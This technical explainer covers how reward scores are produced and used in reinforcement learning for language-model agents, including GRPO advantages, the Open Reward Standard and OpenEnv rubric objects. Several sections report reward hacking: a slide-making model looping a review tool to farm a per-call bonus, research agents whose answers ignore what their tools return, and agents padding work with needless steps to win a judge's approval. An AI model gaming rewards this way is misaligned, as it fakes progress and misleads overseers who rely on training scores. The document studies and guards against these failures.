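# Where reward signals come from in reinforcement learning for language models

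## How scores train a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own behaviour. The model attempts a task, code scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers apply the method to language models after the initial training on text, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and work that needs tools, such as querying a database or running commands. Nobody has to write out a correct solution for the model to copy, but the model learns only from the score, so the results depend heavily on the code that computes it.

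When a model answers a maths question, a program compares the answer with the key, so developers have little to decide about when to score it. A model that uses tools may act twenty times before it finishes, so its developers have to choose whether to score every action or only the result. They also have to choose which software should hold the scoring code, and whether the score should come from a fixed check or another model's judgement.

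### A shop assistant

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated online shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the shop's assistant and has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer. Suppose the customer wants to exchange a delivered office chair for the cheapest version of the same chair. The assistant has to

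1. look up the customer's account, which gives it a list of orders;
2. retrieve the right order, which gives it the chair's item number;
3. find the replacement among the versions of that product;
4. call the exchange tool, which writes the exchange to the database.

The steps must come in this order because the exchange tool needs the order number, the old and new item numbers and a payment method, and the assistant can only get these by looking them up. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models in a later version of this shop and found that in every successful attempt, the order and item numbers in the final write came from earlier lookups. Their attempts took five to eight tool calls, with a median of five lookups before the first write, but four steps are enough to show how scoring works.

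The language model being trained is called the policy. (This is unrelated to the shop's written rules on returns and exchanges, which Yao and colleagues also call a policy.) The environment is the software that holds the task and the database, runs the tools and tracks what has changed. A turn is one output of the model, together with any tool calls it makes and their results. The exchange takes four turns, not counting small talk with the customer. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the customer's request to the last action. The trainer is the program that collects episodes and their scores and updates the policy. A scorer is any code or model that turns behaviour into a number, which researchers usually call the reward.

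*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes an episode as a sequence

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task prompt, each $a_t$ is something the model wrote, and each later $o_t$ is what the environment returned. All of them are strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Only the tokens in the $a_t$ came from the policy, so only those count in training. As *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, the trainer masks out the rest. The order record sits in the assistant's context and influences what it does next, but the trainer does not teach it to write order records.

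In the original shop, the scorer is a short program that runs when the conversation ends. It compares the final database with the one correct outcome, checks whether the assistant told the customer any figures the task called for, and returns 1 if both checks pass and 0 if either fails. This is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole episode based on its end result. Yao and colleagues point out that it can miss problems, such as an assistant making the right change without first asking the customer to confirm it.

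### From four scores to an update

A score of 1 means little until the trainer has something to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the comparison that now dominates, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt is going at each token. That is expensive, and it is hard to do accurately when the only score arrives at the last token. GRPO drops the second model. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the yardstick. For episode $i$ with score $r_i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

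$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. According to Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 8 or 16 is the convention. Four will do for the shop:

| Episode | What the assistant did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanged the chair for the cheapest version | 1 | +1.73 |
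| 2 | Retrieved the right order, then wrote the wrong replacement | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Retrieved the right order and replacement, but never called the exchange tool | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Looked up the wrong customer | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from it is 0.5625 for the successful episode and 0.0625 for each of the three failures. These average 0.1875, so the population standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The successful episode gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Dividing by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, which are in the same proportions.) The trainer then raises the probability of the tokens in episodes with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can go, and an optional penalty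 for drifting from a reference model, but neither changes the advantage.

In standard GRPO, every token the model wrote in an episode receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* set this rule for single answers, and *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) states it for agents that take many turns. The rule is crude. The assistant retrieved the right order in both episodes 1 and 2, but the trainer reinforces that call in episode 1 and discourages it in episode 2. These errors partly cancel. If the account lookup was the same in episodes 1, 2 and 3, its advantages add up to 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 = +0.58, so on balance the trainer reinforces it. The lookup of the wrong customer appears only in episode 4 and gets −0.58. Correct steps appear in all the successes and only some of the failures, so with enough episodes the signal is usable, though noisy. Other methods try to do better by giving each turn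 its own advantage.

If all four episodes fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Episode 3 was one call away from a correct exchange, but it scores zero like episode 4, so both affect training in the same way. The policy also stays the same if all four episodes succeed.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy succeeds at a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses scored pass or fail is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 25%, about 32% of groups of four are unanimous and produce no update. At 5%, about 66% of groups of eight are. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation of a group's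 scores sets the size of the whole update from that group. The standard deviation is zero if the group is unanimous, 0.433 for one success in four, and 0.5, the maximum, for an even split.

*DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose attempts all received the same score and samples more tasks until the batch is full. This works, but it requires extra episodes. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to assess image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical scores. Resampling removed all of them and improved the results slightly, but it needed 1.866 times as many attempts, and the project went back to plain GRPO. Hugging Face's widely used open-source implementation of GRPO logs the share of attempts in such groups during training, according to its manual, *GRPO Trainer*.

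Because the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the advantages depend only on the relative spacing of scores within a group. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the extra hundredth is noise in the scorer rather than real progress, the trainer amplifies it into a full-sized update. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. Hugging Face's software offers this as a setting, with a warning that the size of updates then depends on the raw scale of the scores. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists further variants, including GSPO and GMPO, which weight or clip the update differently but do not change how the scores are produced.

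### Four places for the scoring code

Nothing in the formula depends on where $r_i$ came from, and software designers have put the scorer in quite different places. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, built the same environments in six frameworks, the software packages that connect environments to trainers. They found four designs:

- A tool server can return a score with every tool response, so that the trainer only has to read it, as in the Open Reward Standard (ORS) from the company General Reasoning.
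- A rubric object, a component inside the environment, can compute a score from the model's action and the environment's response at each step, as in Meta's OpenEnv and Prime Intellect's Verifiers.
- A separate verification service can evaluate the whole episode once it is over, as in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym.
- A function that belongs to the training script can compute the score from what the environment returned, as in SkyRL Gym, from a Berkeley group, and Axon-RL's GEM.

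These designs determine when the scoring code runs and who owns it, but not what it does. For example, the tool server could run the shop's database comparison after each call and attach the result to the response. A rubric object could run it inside the environment, a verification service could run it after the customer has gone, or a training script could fetch the final database and run the comparison itself. The program would be the same in each case and would return the same 1 for the finished exchange.

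A developer can put any of three kinds of scorer in any of the four places: a deterministic check, which makes the score a verifiable reward; a reward model, which is trained to output scores, usually on human preferences; or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the work. A judge might rate how clearly the assistant explained the price difference, which comparing databases can't measure. Hugging Face's trainer accepts a Python function or a trained reward model through the same argument. Kolavi and colleagues also treat the contents of a reward function as a separate question from the four designs. Each kind of scorer makes its own kinds of mistakes, wherever it runs.

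The word "rubric" is used in two senses. Hugging Face's *Concepts*, part of the documentation for OpenEnv, defines a rubric as a "composable unit of reward computation" that lives inside the environment. It may be just a string comparison. In many research papers, a rubric is a written list of grading criteria that a model judge applies. Calling the software a "rubric object" and the text a "criteria list" distinguishes them.

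Where a score is computed does not fully determine when it is given. A tool server that scores every response can return 0 until the last one, and a rubric object can wait until the episode ends to return a score. Kolavi and colleagues describe training-script functions and post-episode verification as giving infrequent scores by default, while tool servers and rubric objects can give frequent or infrequent scores, depending on how the developer writes them.

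### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers describe rewards as "sparse" or "dense", but "dense" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean that rewards are given often or that a reward gives partial credit. Kolavi and colleagues use the first meaning. For them, a sparse reward is given only at the end of an episode, and a dense one is given at every step, token or intermediate goal. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a command-line terminal, uses the second meaning, for a score that counts how many checks the finished work passes. Zhou and colleagues' dense reward in the shop also gives partial credit, measuring how much of the required database change the assistant got right over the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses both meanings in its survey of earlier work. It describes scores on individual searches as "dense per-step credit",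 and a score that grades a final answer by its overlap with the correct one as a "dense token-F1 reward".

The two properties vary independently, as the shop shows:

| | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Once per episode** | 1 if the final database is correct, otherwise 0 | The share of required database fields that are correct at the end |
| **At every turn** | 1 or 0 for each call, such as whether it retrieved the right order | A number from 0 to 1 for each call, such as how relevant the products it found were |

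It is clearer to use "reward frequency" for how many times a score arrives in an episode, and "graded reward" for a score that allows partial credit. When every attempt in a group would get the same pass-or-fail score, a graded reward can still provide a training signal without arriving more often. *T1* began with pass-or-fail scores, but many tasks were too hard for its model to finish, so attempts that met some of the requirements scored zero, as did those that met none. Counting passed checks at the end separated them. In the shop example, four failed exchanges with end scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 would get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would give all four an advantage of zero. In both cases, the scorer runs only once per episode. So when an experiment finds that "dense" rewards beat "sparse" ones, the reason may be partial credit rather than reward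 frequency.

How often an environment emits scores also doesn't determine how the trainer uses them. The reward functions in Hugging Face's trainer return one number per attempt, so if the environment scores each of four turns, those scores first have to be combined into a single $r_i$, usually by adding them. If they are added, standard GRPO treats an episode scored 0, 0, 0, 1 the same as an episode that receives a single score of 1 at the end.

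### Two claims to test

Kolavi and colleagues claim that "dense rewards train faster and more stably", though they concede that sparse rewards are simpler to define and harder to game. They also conclude that "reward timing matters more than reward content". Both claims may well be right, and the group's experience of building the same environment six times gives them some weight. But the benchmarks in their guide measure concurrent sessions and latency, not learning. They support the second claim mostly with arguments about convenience: a score per call is awkward when success can only be judged at the end, and a score at the end gives no signal along the way. It seems fairer to treat both claims as hypotheses.

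Testing the first requires agreement on what "stably" means. Training is stable when the measured reward and an independent measure of quality improve together, across repeated runs and without collapse. Researchers tend to check parts of this definition. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) looks for a "rise-then-collapse" pattern in validation scores and compares the spread of results over five random seeds. *InftyThink+* (2026) repeated one configuration three times and tracked the training reward alongside accuracy on three mathematics tests. The independent measure matters because a policy can raise its score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking, and the reward curve can still be smooth when this happens. A fair test would also change only the number of scores per episode and leave partial credit alone, since Kolavi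 and colleagues use "dense" to mean frequent.

The way GRPO computes advantages poses a problem for the second claim. If the trainer adds up an episode's scores before computing advantages, it uses only the total, which depends on what the scorer rewards and not on when each score arrived. Timing can then matter only indirectly, for instance because scoring every turn gives credit for things that a final check would ignore, which changes the content of the reward. Timing can matter more when the trainer keeps the scores separate and gives each turn its own advantage. Separating the effects of timing and content would require runs that move the same scorer to different points in the episode and runs that change the scorer but keep the timing fixed, all with the same trainer.

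## Rewards returned with each tool call

The Open Reward Standard (ORS) is a protocol that puts the scoring code inside the tools. It specifies the messages that a trainer and an environment exchange over HTTP, and the environment's developer decides everything else. The same environment can run on a laptop, on a company's own servers or on OpenReward, a hosting platform that offers more than 330 environments, according to Kolavi and colleagues.

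### A session, call by call

The Python toolkit from OpenReward defines the messages. An episode goes like this:

1. The trainer asks the server for its list of tasks and picks one.
2. The trainer opens a session. The server sets up the environment for that task, such as a shop database containing the office chair order, and keeps track of its state.
3. The trainer fetches the task's prompt and the list of tools, and gives both to the policy.
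4. The policy writes a tool call. The trainer forwards it to the server, which runs the tool and returns an object called a ToolOutput.
5. The trainer adds the result to the policy's context, and the policy writes its next call.

A ToolOutput has four fields. The "blocks" field holds the text or images the tool produced, "reward" is an optional number, "finished" marks whether the episode is over, and "metadata" holds anything else the author wants to record.

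Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* includes a complete toy example in which the model has to repeat a given word. The environment has one tool, and the same few lines of code run it and compute the reward. The tool compares the model's text with the target. If they match, it returns the text "match", a reward of 1 and a "finished" flag set to true. Otherwise it returns "no match", a reward of 0 and the flag set to false, so the model can try again.

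The shop could work the same way, since the author of each task knows the correct exchange. Suppose the server pays 0.1 for each lookup that retrieves a record the exchange needs, and 1 for the exchange itself:

| Call | Blocks | Reward | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's account | The customer's orders | 0.1 | No |
| Retrieve the order | The chair's item number | 0.1 | No |
| Look up versions of the chair | Item numbers and prices | 0.1 | No |
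| Exchange the chair | Confirmation | 1 | Yes |

This assumes that the server can check a call when it happens, which is easy for the first two calls because only one customer and one order are right. The third is harder because the server can check that the assistant fetched the right list of chairs, but not that it identified the cheapest one. Only the item number in the fourth call shows that.

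Even the exchange is awkward to score immediately. If the server ends the episode right after it, the assistant can't tell the customer the price difference. If the session stays open, a later call could change the database again after the exchange has received a reward of 1. The tool also receives only its own arguments, so the server can't tell whether the customer agreed to the exchange first, unless the assistant also talks to the customer through a tool. If the assistant gives up without making another call, there is no tool response to attach a score to.

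### Environments that score only one call

Authors can avoid most of these problems by leaving the reward field empty until the end. SETA, a set of 1,376 ORS tasks in a command-line terminal, does this. Each task comes with a prompt, data files, a test program and a file of weights. The policy can call the other tools any number of times without receiving a score. When it calls submit_solution, the environment runs the tests and uses the weights to combine the results into a single outcome reward.

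Giving the reward only at the end is sensible for terminal work, where a half-written program may fail every test even though the approach is sound. It also seems to be common. skills.sh's *generate-ors-env* (2026), a set of instructions for building ORS environments, describes three kinds of environment, and two of them (simple games and computer use) give their reward at the end. Only the third, in which the model works in a sandbox, has a place for a reward in each tool, even though the instructions call the reward in every ToolOutput the standard's defining feature.

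### What the trainer keeps

Hugging Face's trainer, TRL, connects to an ORS server through an adapter that presents each of the server's tools as a Python function. The adapter records the rewards as they arrive. Once the episode is over, a reward function in the training script reads the record and returns one number for GRPO. By default, Hugging Face uses the last non-null reward of the episode, meaning the last one that wasn't left empty. (If every reward was empty, the function returns no score, which is different from a score of zero.)

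For SETA this is the right rule, because the last reward is the only one. In the shop, the rule discards most of what the server computed. Take the four attempts at the chair exchange again, with the lookups now earning 0.1 each:

| Episode | Rewards returned | Last reward (advantage) | Sum (advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct exchange | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 1 (+1.72) | 1.3 (+1.68) |
| 2. Wrong replacement | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0 (−0.65) | 0.3 (−0.36) |
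| 3. Never called the exchange tool | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 (−0.42) | 0.3 (−0.36) |
| 4. Wrong customer | 0, 0, 0 | 0 (−0.65) | 0 (−0.97) |

Under the default rule, episode 3 scores higher than episode 2 only because it ended on a successful lookup. Episode 2 found all the same records but scores no better than episode 4, which found none of them. Worse, if the session stayed open after the exchange and the assistant retrieved the order again to check it, the 0.1 for that lookup would replace the 1. The default works only if the reward for the last scored call reflects the whole episode. Hugging Face recommends the default for environments with sparse rewards, but a developer who scores every call could easily miss this.

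The adapter also exposes the full list of rewards, so users can write a function that adds them up. The sum distinguishes the assistant that found the right order from the one that looked up the wrong customer, which is presumably why the developer scored the lookups, but it is still one number per episode. Other software supports similar mixtures. Ai2's *Training Tool-Using Models and RL Environments* describes combining intermediate rewards from the environment with a final check.

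Adding up call scores creates two new problems. First, it favours a particular route. If the customer volunteers the order number, the assistant can skip the account lookup, but it then earns 0.1 less for a shorter and equally correct exchange. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* advises developers to check the final state rather than the path where possible, so that the model can find its own strategies. Second, it can reward repetition. Unless the server records which steps it has already rewarded, retrieving the right order 13 times earns 1.3, as much as the whole exchange.

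### A review tool that always succeeded

Something close to this happened to Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, who trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make slide presentations. The model received a business brief and had 14 tools for researching the topic, planning, writing slides, editing them and reviewing the result. Episodes lasted up to 35 turns. The environment followed the OpenEnv interface, not ORS, but it too returned a reward after every action:

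$$r_{\text{step}} = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}}$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the presentation so far, a weighted average of six scores that cover structure, rendering, design, content and how well another model can reconstruct the brief from the slides. The second term, $r_{\text{action}}$, is a small adjustment of +0.01 for an action that succeeds, −0.02 for one that fails and +0.1 for successfully finalizing the presentation.

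Training went well for 200 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,000, the model called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides. At step 300 it still took two productive actions before falling into the same loop. The training reward kept rising throughout:

| Training step | Average training reward from about that step | Quality of presentations | Briefs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.59 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
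| 300 | −0.24 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 | 0% |

The untrained model scored 0.544 for quality, far better than the final policy. The reward curve did not show this decline. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also misread the high variance of rewards around step 300 as a sign that the model was still exploring. When they ran the checkpoint, they found that the variance was left over from the original model's behaviour.

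The loop worked because the review tool reports success whatever state the presentation is in. Each call earned 0.01, and 35 of them earned the 0.35 that the final policy collected per episode. The changes in quality can't be farmed like this. Added over an episode, they cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (Q_t - Q_{t-1}) = Q_T - Q_0$$

A model that improves a slide earns no extra quality reward by spoiling it and improving it again. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam note that rewards of this form, called potential-based shaping, provably leave the best policy unchanged. The guarantee covers only the quality term, not the 0.01 bonus, which grows with every call.

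Even so, the loop was not the best policy available. A presentation with a quality of 0.724, finished in 22 turns without failed calls, would earn roughly 1.0 by the same formula, almost three times as much. So the bonus on its own doesn't explain why training settled on the loop. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name three causes:

- **The bonus.** It made a tool with no risk of failure a local optimum, since more productive tools sometimes fail and lose reward.
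- **No penalty for drift.** They had switched off GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from the original model. Clipping limited each update, but small updates in the same direction still added up.
- **Groups of two.** With only two attempts to compare, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap.

This account is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one factor at a time. Judging by the training logs, penalties also seem to have mattered at least as much as the bonus. Output that the software couldn't parse scored −2, a failed call scored −1, and the average reward never rose above zero. A model in that position can gain far more by avoiding penalties than by collecting hundredths of a point, which would favor the review tool because it could not fail.

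A script that added 0.01 per successful call after the episode would have created the same incentive, so the timing of the rewards did not cause the problem. Scoring each call, however, prompts the developer to decide how much reward each call should get, and the easiest thing to check is whether it ran without an error.

### Searching without reading

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a related failure in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources. In what they call tool-call hacking, the model earns a high reward by making well-formed calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. This can happen even when individual calls aren't scored, since the agents they criticise receive only a score for correct formatting and a score for the final answer.

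Ma and colleagues' main example is DeepResearcher, an existing agent that they retrained with a wider choice of tools. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. This shows that it relied heavily on one tool, though it may have been reading the snippets in the search results. In a more direct test, they replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it wanted. They say they saw this consistently, but they illustrate it with one case and give no rate.

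Their remedy adds scores for individual steps that are designed to be harder to earn with empty calls. Every piece of evidence that a tool returns has an identifier. In its next step, the model must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers. A program gives +1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and any identifiers it cites exist, and −1 otherwise. The trainer averages these scores over the episode, so extra calls don't raise the total as they did in the slide environment.

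A model could still pass this check by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing. A second score makes that harder by having the training software pick a step and alter the evidence. If the model had said "yes, helpful", the software replaces the cited text with something irrelevant and measures how far the model's probability of saying "yes" falls. If the model had said "no", the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far that probability rises. A model that ignores what it retrieves gets no reward from this score in either case. A third component starts by rewarding answers that the cited evidence supports, as rated by a model judge, and shifts towards rewarding correct answers as the policy improves.

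The resulting agent did better than the retrained DeepResearcher with the same tools. Its word overlap with the reference answers was 54.9 versus 50.3 on HotpotQA and 68.3 versus 61.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The agent had also learned from worked examples by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning, so the rewards may not account for all of the improvement, but a version trained only on the examples scored 42.2 and 37.6. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed, which suggests that rewards for intermediate behaviour can stabilise training as well as disrupt it, depending on which behaviour they reward.

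### Gates and penalties

A simpler defence is to count the call scores only if the final result is right. The slide-making loop would then score zero, and so would 13 lookups of the same order. The drawback is that all failures score the same. In the shop example, episodes 2, 3 and 4 all drop to zero, as under pass-or-fail scoring, so the lookups no longer help to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They can only separate one success from another, and padding still raises the score of a success, so an assistant that completes the exchange after ten rewarded lookups scores higher than one that needed three.

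Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use a softer gate and add a score for calls that can only take points away. They trained models to fix software and work in a terminal. Each attempt gets +1 or −1 for its outcome. Each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug, gets +1 or −1 depending on whether it met its goal, and the stage score counts for 0.5 if the attempt succeeded but only 0.2 if it failed. Each call then gets 0 if it is acceptable and −1 if it breaks a rule, and a violation caps the reward for that step at −1:

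| | Stage met its goal | Stage missed its goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt succeeded** | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Attempt failed** | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| **Attempt succeeded, but the call broke a rule** | −1 | −1 |
| **Attempt failed, and the call broke a rule** | −1 | −1.2 |

No step in a failed attempt can outscore an acceptable step in a successful one. But when every attempt fails, the scores can still differ (−0.8 and −1.2, for example), which provides a training signal. Wang and colleagues use these combined scores only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise they use only the outcome, which provides enough contrast by itself.

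The rules for calls target empty activity:

- running the same command three times in a row;
- commands that do nothing, such as a timed pause;
- printing fixed text;
- scripts that only print fixed text;
- a turn before the last one that takes no action;
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed in between.

A program checks all of them on the recorded attempt, so here too individual calls get scores that don't come from the tool server.

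Wang and colleagues needed these rules because a model judge decides whether some stages met their goals, and the policy learned to get its approval with unnecessary steps such as rerunning a test. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the call penalty. With the penalty, the model fixed 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software problems. Without it, the model fixed 49.4% and made 18.7% more tool calls. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training, whereas the model trained with the penalty almost never did.

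The slide environment had penalties too, and they seem to have made matters worse. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's model lost points when a call failed, which discouraged it from using the tools that did real work. Wang and colleagues' model instead loses points for calls that accomplish nothing, even if they succeed, and a failed command alone brings no penalty. A rule against repetition would have caught the review loop on its third turn. Such rules can also penalize legitimate behavior, such as pausing while a long job finishes, and they catch only the tricks that somebody thought to list.

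Neither remedy works automatically with a server that scores calls as they happen. An ORS server can return −1 for a repeated command, because the session keeps its state and rewards can be negative. But TRL's default function would ignore that −1 once a later call returned a score, so the developer has to write a function that adds the penalties to the final result. A gate depends on the outcome, which isn't available yet when early calls are scored, so the server has to either hold back those scores until the last call or leave the calculation to the training script.

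## Rubric objects inside the environment

Many papers use "rubric" to mean a list of written grading criteria, but in OpenEnv a rubric is a software component that computes a reward. The OpenEnv developer Darktex (2025), in *[RFC] Add RFC 004* first proposed these components as "reward pipelines", a less ambiguous name, but renamed them "rubrics" 12 days later.

In ORS, the tool that carries out an action also returns the reward for it. In OpenEnv, one piece of code carries out the action and a separate rubric object scores the result.

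### One method, one number

Every rubric has a `forward` method that takes an action (what the policy did) and an observation (what the environment sent back) and returns a number. The first example in OpenEnv's *Rubrics* tutorial returns 1 if a message is 5 to 20 characters long and 0 otherwise.

The environment runs as a server, and the rubric runs there too. When the trainer sends an action, the environment's step() function

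1. carries out the action, for example by running the policy's code;
2. puts the results in an observation;
3. passes the action and the observation to the rubric, and writes the number it gets back into the observation's reward field;
4. returns the observation to the trainer.

By default, then, every step gets a score. Because the scoring code is separate from the tools, a developer can change the reward without changing the tools, or use the same rubric in another environment. But a plain rubric shares one limit with an ORS tool, because `forward` receives only the latest action and observation. In the shop, the rubric could check that the assistant exchanged the right chair, but not that the customer agreed first, unless the developer puts the conversation in the observation.

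Even when every step gets a score, the trainer may not use them all. The tutorial's recipe for Hugging Face's trainer saves each step's reward in the same variable, so each new reward overwrites the previous one and GRPO gets only the last. That is fine if the policy resubmits a whole program at each step, because the last score covers the finished program. In the shop, the recipe would discard the scores for the lookups, as ORS does by default.

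### Weighted sums and gates

Most of OpenEnv's ready-made rubrics combine smaller ones:

- **WeightedSum** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights must sum to 1.
- **Gate** returns 0 if a score is below a threshold, and otherwise passes the score on unchanged.
- **Sequential** runs rubrics in order. As soon as one returns 0, it returns 0 and skips the rest.
- **LLMJudge** sends a prompt to a language model and reads a number from the reply.

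There are also two containers that hold several rubrics, such as one for each game in a collection, and let the developer's code choose which one to use at each step.

The tutorial builds a coding environment from the first three. A gate checks that the code compiles. If it does, a weighted sum gives 0.7 of the weight to the share of tests passed and 0.3 to style. Suppose a program compiles, passes two of three tests and scores 0.6 for style:

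$$0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.467 + 0.18 = 0.647$$

The weighted sum is the last stage, so the reward is about 0.65. If the program doesn't compile, the gate returns 0, Sequential stops there, and the reward is 0.

Another version in the tutorial adds a second gate, which requires the program to pass at least half of the tests. With the style score still at 0.6, the two versions give these rewards:

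| Program | Compile gate only | Compile gate and test gate |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 0 of 3 tests | 0.18 | 0 |
| Passes 1 of 3 tests | 0.41 | 0 |
| Passes 2 of 3 tests | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Passes 3 of 3 tests | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The second gate stops the policy from earning points for style with a program that does nothing useful. It also removes the reward for early progress. If four attempts pass 0, 0, 1 and 1 tests, all four score zero and GRPO makes no update, whereas the version with one gate would reinforce the two better attempts.

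The gate's position also matters. A third example in the tutorial puts the compile gate inside the weighted sum, with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. Failing the gate then removes only the compile term, so a program that doesn't compile can still earn 0.3 for style.

The tutorial's style check gives code 0.6 if it contains two blank lines in a row and 1 otherwise. Python's official style guide asks for two blank lines between top-level functions, so the check penalizes code that follows the guide. This is only a toy example, but such a mistake would be hard to notice from a reward of 0.647.

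### Reasons for the design

According to OpenEnv, three problems led to rubric objects. Each environment's author used to write a reward function in their own format, so reusing part of one meant copying the code. Rewards with several criteria turned into nested if-statements, and there was no consistent way to find out which criterion had caused a low score. Slow checks, such as calls to a model judge, were hard to run in parallel.

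Darktex modelled the solution on PyTorch, where developers build a neural network by nesting modules. Rubrics nest in the same way, and each parent automatically keeps track of its children. Darktex cites two papers as precedents for the gates, RLTF for checks in a fixed order and OpenRubrics for a "gatekeeper mechanism".

The design also follows a general rule in OpenEnv that rewards come from inside the environment, not from external code. Darktex makes rubrics internal, so the policy cannot call them as tools, though a rubric may itself call an outside service such as a database or a model judge. This is a sensible precaution, because a policy that could call its own scorer could try out answers until one scored well. It doesn't prevent reward hacking in general, since the policy can still learn from the rewards which behaviour the rubric scores too highly.

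Since each component is a separate object, training code can list the components by name and read their latest scores. For the program above, the log would show 1 for compiling, 0.667 for tests and 0.6 for style. A developer can also attach a hook, a function that runs after each evaluation and records the result. If the average reward rises by 0.12 during training, the policy may be passing more tests, or it may only have learned to leave out blank lines, which adds 0.12 (0.3 × 0.4). A developer can tell which happened from the component scores. In the slide-making environment, separate logs for presentation quality and the bonus per action would probably have exposed the review loop much earlier.

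One weakness of these logs is that they can report old scores as current. A rubric saves its score when it runs, and Sequential stops after a component scores zero. If a program compiles at one step but not at the next, the test and style components should still hold their scores from the earlier step, and a log that reads every component would include them. A hook avoids this because it only fires when the component runs.

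Second, the tutorial reads the scores from an environment object in the same program, but a trainer usually reaches the environment through a client. The client methods in OpenEnv's *Core API* return observations and rewards but don't give access to the rubric, so the environment has to send the component scores with the observation. Another contributor, adithya-s-k, proposed a standard format for this in *Implement multi-component reward schema and REPL rubric metadata*.

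Rubrics are optional, and an environment can use one only for logging. OpenEnv gives the example of its chess environment, where the rubric records what happened and computes its own scores, but the trainer receives the reward that the game already provides.

OpenEnv also recommends using the same rubric for training and evaluation, as "one source of truth" about what makes a good response. This keeps the two consistent, but a policy that learns to exploit a flaw in the rubric will also score well in evaluation. A second measure, such as tests that the rubric never uses, is therefore still necessary.

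### One score at the end

Some results are known only when the episode is over, such as who won a chess game. For these, OpenEnv has a TrajectoryRubric class, which stores every action and observation and returns 0 (or another fixed number) until an observation marks the episode as done. It then passes the whole record to the developer's scoring function. In the shop, this function could check that the customer agreed before the exchange, which a plain rubric can't do. Since a plain rubric scores every step, the same interface supports both per-step and per-episode rewards.

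A separate method, compute_step_rewards(), divides the final score among the steps. Developers can write their own rule or use a ready-made version with exponential discounting, for which OpenEnv gives the formula

$$r_t = \gamma^{\,T-1-t} R$$

where $R$ is the final score, $T$ is the number of steps, $t$ counts the steps from 0, and $\gamma$ is the discount. With a discount of 0.9 and a final score of 1, the chair exchange gets these rewards:

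| Step | Reward returned by step() | Reward from compute_step_rewards() |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's account | 0 | 0.729 |
| Retrieve the order | 0 | 0.81 |
| Look up versions of the chair | 0 | 0.9 |
| Exchange the chair | 1 | 1 |

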